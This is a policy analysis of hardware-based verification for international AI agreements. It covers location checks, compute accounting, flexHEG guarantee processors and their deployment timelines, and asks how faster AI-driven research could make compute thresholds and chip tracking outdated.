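# Could automated AI research outpace verification built into AI chips?

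## What chip-based checks verify and how research could outdate them

Proposals for chip-based verification would use AI chips themselves to let one government confirm that another is keeping an agreement to limit AI development. AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Each chip, or equipment attached to it, would supply evidence of where the chip is, how much it computes or what it runs. Engineers call such a function a hardware-enabled mechanism.

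One objection to chip-based checks is that AI research moves too fast for hardware to keep up. A check that fits today's training methods could be useless by the time enough chips include it, and AI systems now do a growing part of the research.

### Training, inference and FLOP

Developers train a model by feeding very large amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers and, after each batch, shifting the numbers slightly to improve the output. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers. The same AI chip can do either job, but the data traffic differs. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging large updates to its numbers, while a group of chips answering questions needs to send little more than text outside the group.

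Compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that make up nearly all of this work. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and a compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies, for example 10^25 FLOP. An H100 has a theoretical peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 10,000 H100s would need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, or close to 7 million chip-hours.

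### Location, quantity, content

A location check uses a chip's response time to calculate the farthest it could be from a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key stored inside it and returns the result, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, each millisecond of round trip allows at most 150 kilometres of distance, so an answer within 4 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 600 kilometres away. Slow cables and busy routers add delay, so they can only make a chip look farther away than it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the private key as the main security problem. Anyone who extracts it can answer from a machine beside the server while the chip is on another continent. A low-tech alternative is to send inspectors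 to count the chips and install cameras, which could begin at once if governments allowed it.

Usage metering counts the operations a chip performs so that a verifier can compare the total with a limit. The count alone is weak evidence of a violation, because a busy data centre performs a huge number of operations for legitimate reasons. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests the register, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. For example, a site with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days. On the assumptions above, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million, so the operator must account for a little over half of the site's chip-hours to rule out such a run.

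Workload attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which program or kind of work a chip has run. In one proposed design, called a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor saves snapshots of the chip's memory, and a verifier compares them with the workload the operator declared. Another method is to rerun part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Workload attestation is the most informative of the checks and the hardest to build, because the operator has to convince a rival state without giving away the model. Some recent chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run code they have both reviewed on data that neither shows the other. This protection probably won't hold against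 every attack a state could mount.

### Why compute

Chip-based checks are a stand-in for examining what governments worry about, which is what a model can do. Nobody, including a model's own developer, can yet reliably identify its dangerous properties from its inner workings. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists for the UN Scientific Advisory Board, starts from that gap and gives five reasons for turning to compute. First, frontier development needs compute, in amounts that roughly doubled every six months over a decade. Second, compute is detectable, because large clusters of chips take up buildings and draw power. Third, it is excludable, because a government can withhold chips more easily than ideas or files, which anyone can copy. Fourth, verifiers can measure it. Fifth, it is concentrated, because TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips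 and only a few firms hold enough of them to work at the frontier.

Research could undermine some of these reasons more easily than others. Chips will remain physical objects that someone can count, whatever happens to training methods. But the need for a great many chips in frontier development depends on the methods now in use, as does the assumption that the chips will sit together in large, conspicuous buildings. The concentration of manufacturing depends on how hard it is to copy TSMC.

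Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onward rather than rely on finding secret data centres, partly because distributed training (training one model on chips at several sites) lets many small facilities act as one, and partly because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Their scheme needs a trustworthy initial count of chips, from either self-reports with inspections or monitoring at the factories, and then unbroken tracking.

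Besides hardware checks, the UN board lists other sources of evidence, including audits by people, software records that are difficult to falsify, and legal protection for employees who report violations. It considers it technically feasible now for developers to notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and for the company renting out the chips to confirm the notice before granting access. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about what hardware checks good enough for rival states would require, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

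### What there is to verify

Chip-based checks verify very little so far. The United States and China, which any serious limit would have to bind, have no agreement on how much training compute either may use or how many AI chips either may hold, but they have begun a dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session was part of the trade consultations of September 2026. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments then agreed to establish the dialogue formally, hold the next round in November and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

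The September agreement has no verification or enforcement terms, and the incident channel is unfinished. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defines an incident.

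President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said afterwards in a television interview that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major operation should start without a person's involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At the White House on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on their content, their timing or how they would apply. The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in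 it. Officials set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, again under the trade consultations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. They could begin to define the guardrails at that session.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding. Chip-based checks would be of almost no help, because an officer's approval of a strike happens in the chain of command, not on the chip. Neither a chip's location nor a count of its operations would reveal that approval, and a signed record of the program it ran would show at most that the software asked for it. The checks are better suited to promises not to train models with more than a set amount of computation, not to move chips out of declared sites, or to use certain chips only for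 inference.

Such a promise may be a long way off. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The mood at the summit didn't favor arms control either. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente, and the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions three days before the leaders met. But Trump, who had long argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China, came home and announced guardrails. Governments can change their positions within a week but can't change hardware that fast, which is the best reason to ask now which checks would still work if governments wanted them in, say, 2029.

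### How much of the research AI now does

The answer depends on how quickly research changes what the checks measure. Automated research, meaning AI research and engineering done largely by AI systems, with or without human direction, could speed up that change. There are few measurements of it, and the most striking is a company's rating of its own work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads". Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so the percentages deserve some suspicion. The increase is harder to dismiss, unless the ratings became much more lenient over those six months.

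However, AI's share of the work differs from the speed-up it produces. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% exactly as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. This estimate is crude because it leaves out AI's help with work that people still lead and ignores projects that nobody would have attempted without AI. But it shows why the 26% is compatible with another Anthropic finding, reported in a system card (the document that a developer publishes about a model's tests), that there was no sustained twofold acceleration.

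In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and others studied the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and that research produces still better AI, which would make acceleration compound. They found that such loops are not yet self-sustaining. Roughly, a gain in AI capability does not yet produce a further gain of the same size by itself, and people and added resources make up the difference.

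According to these findings, AI does much more of the research than it did at the start of 2026 but has not transformed the pace of that research. This is little support either for claiming that checks will be obsolete within months or for assuming that the pace of 2026 will hold for the several years new chips need to spread. Anthropic's index covers only work on AI at a single developer, so it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up chip design, let alone the construction of chip factories.

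### Three ways a check goes out of date

Even with an accurate meter and an honest operator, a site can stay below a compute limit and still produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. This can happen when better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability. In the earlier example of a site with 20,000 chips, the operator had to account for a little over half of its chip-hours. If researchers find a way to get the same model for half the compute, the operator must account for about three-quarters. If they cut the requirement to a tenth, the operator must account for 95%, and small errors in the register could hide a training run. Developers can also shift effort to phases that the rule doesn't cover. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, but acknowledge that agreements may later have to deal with inference or with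 training after that stage. The remedy is to change the rule, which requires a negotiation, perhaps a more demanding one each time, but may not require new chips.

In other cases the activity moves to hardware without the check. Most AI chips already sold and in use lack verification functions meant for agreements. A scheme may also exempt small sites, or chips that its drafters did not class as AI chips, and a developer can rent capacity in a country that never joined. Such moves are hard for a verifier to detect because every monitored chip still gives correct readings. They are also inconvenient, since the chips are slower, scattered or poorly connected, but research on distributed training reduces that inconvenience. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, and conclude that monitoring may have to reach even fairly small data centres.

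A check can also be broken, or be missing from new chips. An attacker who extracts a private key, defeats a tamper-proof enclosure or finds a flaw in the code that signs the reports can falsify the evidence from then on. AI systems that are good at finding flaws in software and circuits would make such attacks easier, though defenders could use the same systems to find the flaws before the chips ship. Chips without the check would take longer to appear. A country that learns to design and manufacture competitive AI chips for itself can leave the verification function out, and AI help with chip design might let it do so sooner. These failures are the hardest to repair, because a flaw in the silicon may mean replacing the chips, and a verifier can't add the function to chips that another country makes for itself.

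One advance can work in more than one of these ways. On the earlier assumptions, 5,000 unmonitored H100s would need about 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If a better training method cuts the compute requirement to a tenth, 500 chips (about 60 servers with eight chips each) can train an equivalent model in the same time. The method makes the threshold less meaningful, and it also makes a stock of forgotten hardware that was too small to worry about large enough to matter.

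All of this could happen without automated research. Human researchers were reducing the compute needed for a given capability long before Claude led any share of the work, and a verification scheme would have to cope with their progress anyway. Automation changes how quickly checks become outdated relative to how quickly they can be replaced, and it may speed up both. It may also help with inspections. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both governments could examine a rival's model and report only the answer, which no human inspector could do without learning secrets. But automation helps less when replacing a check means replacing hardware. An AI system can propose and test a new training method in software, and it can rewrite a monitoring program nearly as fast, but it cannot recall a million chips from data centres in another country.

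## From design to wide use: how long verification hardware takes

If research changes faster than hardware, one answer is to build hardware with rules that governments can rewrite after it is installed. The most developed proposal is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or flexHEG, the sealed enclosure with a secure processor mentioned earlier. The flexibility helps only once the hardware is in most of the chips that matter, and estimates of how long that will take range from about four to twelve years.

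### Inside a flexHEG

In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), the secure processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so all instructions and data going in or out of the chip pass through it. Later papers call it the guarantee processor.

An agreed rule might forbid training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP without a licence. To enforce it, the guarantee processor reads the instructions and data on their way to the chip and keeps a running count of the operations. A large run uses thousands of chips, so their guarantee processors identify one another with cryptographic keys, encrypt the traffic between them and combine their counts without counting any work twice. If the run stays under the limit, the processors sign a statement saying so, which the developer can give to a foreign verifier without revealing how the model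 works. If the count reaches the limit and there is no licence, the processors stop passing data and the run halts. Other rules could cap the size of the training data set, require a standard safety test during training, or encrypt the finished model so that only other flexHEG devices can run it.

The device sends nothing out without its owner's knowledge, and it could work in a building with no internet connection. In theory, software alone could prove some of the same claims with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing anything else. But IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI, because there is so much data to verify.

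How strong the enclosure must be depends on whether the guarantee covers a chip's past or future use. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that checking what a chip did in the past only requires that tampering leave marks an inspector can find. A guarantee about future use requires more, because marks won't deter a government that has decided to break the agreement openly. In that case, the enclosure has to wipe the keys and permanently disable the chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses, before the attacker gets control.

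### Who can change the rules

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, its built-in low-level software. The processor accepts a new version only if enough of the listed parties have signed it. If four of five parties must sign, any two can block a change, and if all five must sign, each has a veto. The United States and China would each probably insist on a veto over software that can stop their data centres. The rules could then change only as fast as the two governments could agree, however quickly engineers wrote the new version.

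Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips stop working unless their owners install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, so that nobody keeps running old rules or firmware with known flaws. If governments could also veto updates, any one of them could stop everyone's chips, including its own, by refusing to sign. As a safeguard, they propose a permanently approved basic version that owners could always return to. It might only limit how many chips can work together. But a developer could also return to it to avoid a new rule, so it has to be strict enough for the other side to accept.

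Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that when cryptography built into a chip becomes outdated, fixing it requires new hardware, not just an update.

Both governments would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that an international body would eventually have to standardise the design, oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, chips and data centres. They mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, the kind of tampering a rival would worry about. One of their solutions is for each bloc to supply its own guarantee processor, with the device locking itself if the two disagree. They suggest this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%.

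*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says there is no known way to inspect an advanced chip completely without destroying it, or to prove that a surviving chip is identical to the destroyed one. This favours a separate guarantee processor, made with older and coarser technology, over one built into the AI chip. It also adds a negotiation over the design to the years of engineering, and most published lead times leave that negotiation out.

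### Four to twelve years, or a few

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that commercial chips already have much of what verification needs, including ways to prove which software they are running. But they lack protection against an owner who attacks the hardware. CNAS estimates that leading chip firms could add this protection in 18 months to 4 years. Ansari, citing the same research, adds another 4 years for the new chips to spread widely enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

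Petrie and Aarne reach a similar figure by a different method. They guess that adding flexHEGs to all leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. Using data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, they estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. Together, these give a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the chip firm starts working on flexHEGs in earnest.

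The longest estimate comes from *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on a forecasting blog. It interprets the CNAS research as giving 4 to 8 years for hardware that can withstand attacks by a state, subtracts about a year for progress already made, and adds 3 to 5 years to replace the chips in major data centres.

| Estimate | What it covers | Time from a serious start |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, with the deployment time in Ansari | New security functions in AI chips, widely deployed | 5.5 to 8 years |
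| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEGs in new chips, until older chips drop out of frontier work | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Tamper-proof chips throughout major data centres | 6 to 12 years |
| Harack and colleagues | Checks on computation in data centres, without waiting for new chips | "a few years" |

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, largely because their faster options don't need new chips. They too expect new on-chip functions to take several years, and they see no obvious solution to the problem of trust. One faster option uses the confidential computing already in some AI chips. The other uses separate monitoring equipment in data centres, which might take only months to develop and install. With either option, the operator first hands over short digital fingerprints of its data and code. It later loads the originals into a neutral data centre that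 both governments have built and secured together. Software there confirms that the originals match the fingerprints, checks them against the rules and reports only the result.

They base this view on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and distributed training that works almost as well as training at one site. Their scheme must therefore cover small data centres as well as large ones. They judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

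A few years seems plausible for the equipment. That timeline seems less plausible for a jointly run data centre and inspections of every relevant site, because the United States and China have only just agreed to keep talking. There are also technical doubts, since Nvidia did not design the confidential computing in its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Harack and colleagues also acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of network monitoring at scale are still unknown.

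### Prototypes and money

There is little sign that flexHEGs have started moving from design to wide use. Petrie and colleagues described a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of which was for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet their full security requirements. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that an early prototype was successfully demonstrated in November 2024 and that two philanthropic organisations provided about $4 million in funding that month. However, it found no active flexHEG projects as of early 2026. A few start-ups were working on parts of the problem, including Tamper Sec, which is developing physical protection that operators could add to existing servers.

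This is one blogger's account, and chip firms or intelligence agencies may have done more in private. But $4 million is very little for this task, since even the most optimistic estimate the UN board gathered was in the tens of millions of dollars.

If a leading chip firm began work in January 2027, wide deployment would come between mid-2032 and early 2035 on the combined estimate from CNAS and Ansari, or between late 2030 and late 2034 on Petrie and Aarne's estimate. Petrie and Aarne had wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. That target now looks unachievable, and a government that wanted verification in 2029 would have to use another method.

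### What is ready now

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by maturity. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as products or functional prototypes, and include cloud companies' usage records, export controls and physical inspections. "Near-term" mechanisms, such as a register of chips, still need engineering but no fundamental research. The "requires R&D" category covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, including FlexHEGs. The 2024 demonstration hardly changes their status, since nobody has yet tested a full device against physical attacks. "Speculative" mechanisms are concepts with no clear way to build them, such as a chip that starts a large training run only after several governments have signed for it.

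Ansari then rates how well each mechanism suits different kinds of agreement, and finds that those most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. The core of Ansari's treaty system has six parts. Four require R&D: counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, flexHEGs, and off-switches built into the chip. The other two are physical inspection, which could start now, and control of the chip supply chain, which partly exists already. The finding is therefore right about functions inside the chip, but a treaty could start with inspectors and factory monitoring, then add on-chip checks later to reduce the need for visits.

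Inspections also lower the standard the hardware has to meet. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably open and alter individual chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of them. A back door inserted during design or manufacture is the more serious danger, because it would affect a whole production run. If inspectors can examine a sample of chips, it may be enough for the hardware to show signs of tampering rather than prevent it. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that tamper-evident devices added to existing chips would take 3 to 8 years, and fully tamper-proof ones 6 to 12.

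Ansari's ratings are one author's reading of published work, not the result of a formal survey of experts, and the paper's warning about time calls for the same caution. Ansari argues that governments can impose verification functions only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips. The paper's rough estimates are that this period will end around 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. A project that began in January 2027 and took 5.5 to 8 years would miss the earlier date and just make the later one.

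### The chips already sold

New chips spread quickly because total capacity is growing fast. If capacity doubles every *d* months and nobody retires any chips, those sold before today will make up 2^(−*t*/*d*) of capacity after *t* months. With *d* = 10, their share after three years is 2^(−3.6), or about 8%. This fits reasonably well with Petrie and Aarne's displacement times of 2.7 to 3.9 years, for which the formula gives shares of 11% and 4%. But the ten-month doubling time is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it.

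| Capacity doubles every | Old chips' share after 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 10 months | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| 14 months | 30% | 17% | 9% |

For verification, counting should start on the day when every new chip has the function, because the stock of chips without it keeps growing until then. If total capacity doubles every ten months, that stock would reach 3.5 times today's total capacity after 18 months of development, and 28 times after four years. Three years after every new chip has the function, chips without it would make up 8% of capacity in both cases, but the slower development would leave eight times as many of them.

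The share matters most if the agreement is about frontier models. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still have small amounts of unregistered computing power, and think this probably wouldn't prevent governments from controlling the most powerful models. That is reasonable as long as those models need a large part of the world's chips. An agreement to stop anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability is different, because building one takes fewer chips as methods improve.

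If inspectors found 99% of a million H100s that lack verification functions, the missing 10,000 could train a model with 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, under the assumptions used earlier. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years those 10,000 chips could train a model in 29 days that would take 80,000 chips today. By then, their share of world capacity would have fallen by more than 90%.

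Aarne and Petrie would therefore register older chips and look for secret stockpiles, though they think consumer graphics chips could probably be exempt. Harack and colleagues are more wary of that exemption, because the best consumer chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest that operators could also retrofit old chips by replacing the server's network card with one that contains a guarantee processor, or by plugging such a processor into a spare slot. Both would be quicker than waiting for new chips, but an attacker could more easily disconnect the added part from the chip it monitors.

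Another weakness of replacement by growth is that it depends on companies continuing to buy chips rapidly. Electricity shortages or an agreement limiting chip production could slow these purchases. If the doubling time rose from 10 months to 20, chips without the function would still make up 29% of capacity after three years. Governments that wanted to restrict new chips would then have to retrofit or scrap many of the old ones.

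## Location checks on chips already being sold

Location checks avoid most of that wait because software can add them to chips that customers already own. A small team built a demonstration on an Nvidia H100 in a few weeks from readily available software, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported AI chips.

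### From a delay to a distance

In the check described earlier, a server at a known place, often called a landmark, times how long a chip takes to sign a random number with its private key and return it. The number is different every time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The landmark confirms that the right chip signed by checking the signature against the chip's public key, which is listed in a register.

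Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling in each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. In general, the maximum distance is 100 km per millisecond of round trip. The limit given earlier, 150 km per millisecond, is for light in a vacuum and would put this chip within 1,500 km. A suspicious verifier should use the vacuum limit, because a radio link through the air is faster than fibre.

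Suppose a seller says a server went to Johor in Malaysia, just across the water from Singapore, and its chips answer a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore and the Chinese mainland is farther, so under either limit the chips can't be in either place. Putting a relay next to the landmark wouldn't help a smuggler, because the relay would have to forward the number to the real chip and wait for its signature. IAPS therefore considers this method harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise.

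The method is weaker near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local landmark within 1.4 milliseconds to show it was not in China, even assuming signals travel no faster than light in fibre. Ordinary network delays could use up much of that time. Several landmarks help because the chip must be within range of all of them. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes an American proposal of this kind, with reference servers around the world.

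### What the delay cannot show

A slow response proves very little about where a chip is, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected gives no response. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that delay checks show little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

El Español reports that American authorities arrested a man on 1 October 2026, accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. Those servers could not have passed a 10-millisecond test from Singapore, but whoever received them could have blocked the test. The check therefore deters smuggling only if there are consequences when a chip doesn't respond. IAPS suggests using the check to flag possible problems, then following up with a video tour or a visit. It warns that AI could generate a fake video feed, so better AI may weaken video tours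 before it weakens the check itself. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the American bill, suggests periodic on-site audits for sites that stay off the internet for security reasons.

Location also doesn't reveal who is using a chip. The Standard reports that some Chinese companies rent computing power in foreign data centres instead of buying chips. A chip in Malaysia that trains a model for a company in Shanghai would pass every location check. The checks also can't distinguish training a model from using one to answer questions, because the signed reply contains no information about the chip's other work.

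### From optional software to a requirement

In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that Nvidia's products already contained much of the technology needed to track them, and independent experts agreed. Foster co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced that May to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China.

Nvidia resisted tracking mandates but built a tool that could help meet them. In December 2025 it presented optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor power use, faults and how busy their chips are. Nvidia now calls the product Fleet Intelligence. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would work against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

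The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered exports. Delay checks would count, but so would periodic on-site audits, and Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that the text does not require surprise visits. Commerce could carry out the law without any delay checks, although Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found them to be the cheapest option. The passage Rehman quotes covers chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so it appears to exclude chips already installed abroad that stay where they are.

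The bill gained support in November 2026, during an American criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, had smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips in American export audits. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

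EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software assesses location from server readings and communication delays. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the tracking requirement and did not explain how audits would verify location. It also says that the software runs on Hopper chips such as the H100 but offers cryptographic proof of a chip's authenticity only on the two newer generations. The H100 demonstration suggests that Nvidia could do more for the older chips.

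Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent the bill needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence act. House and Senate leaders had already approved its inclusion. As of 4 December, Congress still had to pass the defence act, which it has done every year for half a century. Eastland's sources say the chip bills changed very little in the negotiations. If the one-year deadline is still in the text and the president signs in December, Commerce would have to impose the requirement by December 2027, at least three years before the earliest date for widespread flexHEGs.

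### Feasibility, back doors and lost customers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review, which asked Nvidia for comment and got no response. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers is better evidence of feasibility than a private conversation, and it makes the association's objection hard to defend.

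The objection that location checks are untested is more reasonable. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that location technologies can be brittle and that nobody has tried them at scale. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the trade associations want proof at global scale before any deployment, which makes such proof impossible to obtain. A staged rollout would settle much of this dispute. It should measure how often chips fail the check when they are in their permitted location. If 1 in 200 fails on a given day, a fleet of a million chips would produce 5,000 false alarms that day, far too many for inspectors to investigate individually.

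Nvidia's main public argument has been about security. In August 2025 Nvidia denied building kill switches or back doors into its chips and argued against ever adding them, because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law draws a comparison with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, which only one commercial phone ever used. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that delay checks need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and that the bill requires neither. Signing a random number doesn't let the sender control the chip or see its data.

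This answers the objection to the check itself better than the objection to a product built around it. Fleet Intelligence puts a program on each server that sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia, which gives attackers more to target. The program is open source and can read data but not change it, so the added risk may be small. Customers may worry more about a bill that Foster plans for 2027, according to Infobae. It would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online, which would come close to the kill switch Nvidia warned about.

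Chinese officials have made a similar complaint, warning Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. The technical reply is the same, but it does not address the political objection. A Chinese buyer could accept that the check contains no back door and still not want an American company to keep a list of where the buyer's chips are.

Some opponents expect buyers to switch to other suppliers. A former congressman notes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that strict export rules on American satellites in 1998 encouraged foreign firms to sell satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite precedent is a fair warning, but the Huawei figure is weak evidence about tracking because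 it covers a market where Washington already restricts Nvidia's best chips and Beijing wants domestic ones. At least one reseller in Malaysia is willing to accept tracking. An executive at International Computer Concepts said in Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy.

### Faster research and fewer chips

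Faster AI research would not change the physical limit behind a delay check. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a chip's response time limits how far away it can be, regardless of the training method, the number of sites sharing the work or who wrote the code. A chip in Shanghai, for example, can't reply to a signal from Singapore within 10 milliseconds. Compute limits are more vulnerable because a new training method can suddenly make them too high.

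The proof of identity is less secure, because AI could help attackers extract the stored keys. GPU fingerprinting might remedy this by identifying a chip from its physical behaviour instead of a stored key. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips, which affect how each one performs on the same calculation. A verifier would record these differences before the sale and check for them later.

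Researchers have re-identified up to 100% of GPUs by their fingerprints, but only in small tests, which are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a large fleet. Suppose that any two chips have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being too similar to tell apart. A test of 50 chips contains 1,225 pairs and would probably find no lookalikes, but in a fleet of a million, each chip would have about 100. That may be tolerable if the verifier only compares a chip with its own record, since a random substitute would still fail 9,999 times out of 10,000. The fingerprint must also stay recognisable as the chip ages, heats up and receives new software. For now, fingerprinting is promising as a supplement to keys but not as a replacement for them.

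A harder problem is that location data may be less useful when a dangerous model needs fewer chips. In the earlier example, the 5,000 chips that fail to answer in a fleet of a million could, if they were H100s, complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days. Once better methods cut the compute requirement to a tenth, 500 could do the same job in that time. To rule out a secret run of that length from location data alone, the verifier would then need answers from more than 99.95% of the fleet, up from 99.5%. Ordinary faults and maintenance could make that response rate impossible to reach.

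The pattern of failures would help somewhat in telling faults from diversion. Genuine faults should be scattered across many sites, while chips in a diverted shipment would probably stop responding together. A patient cheat could take a few chips from each of many sites, but would then have to hide each loss from inspectors.

As methods improve, locating a chip still gives the verifier as much information as before, but a nearly complete list of locations gives less assurance because each missing chip can do more. The chips on the list also become a bigger worry. If 500 chips are enough, a developer can rent them in a declared data centre, where they would look like any other customer's and pass every check. Governments would therefore need to know more about who uses the chips and for what, even if they knew where every chip was.

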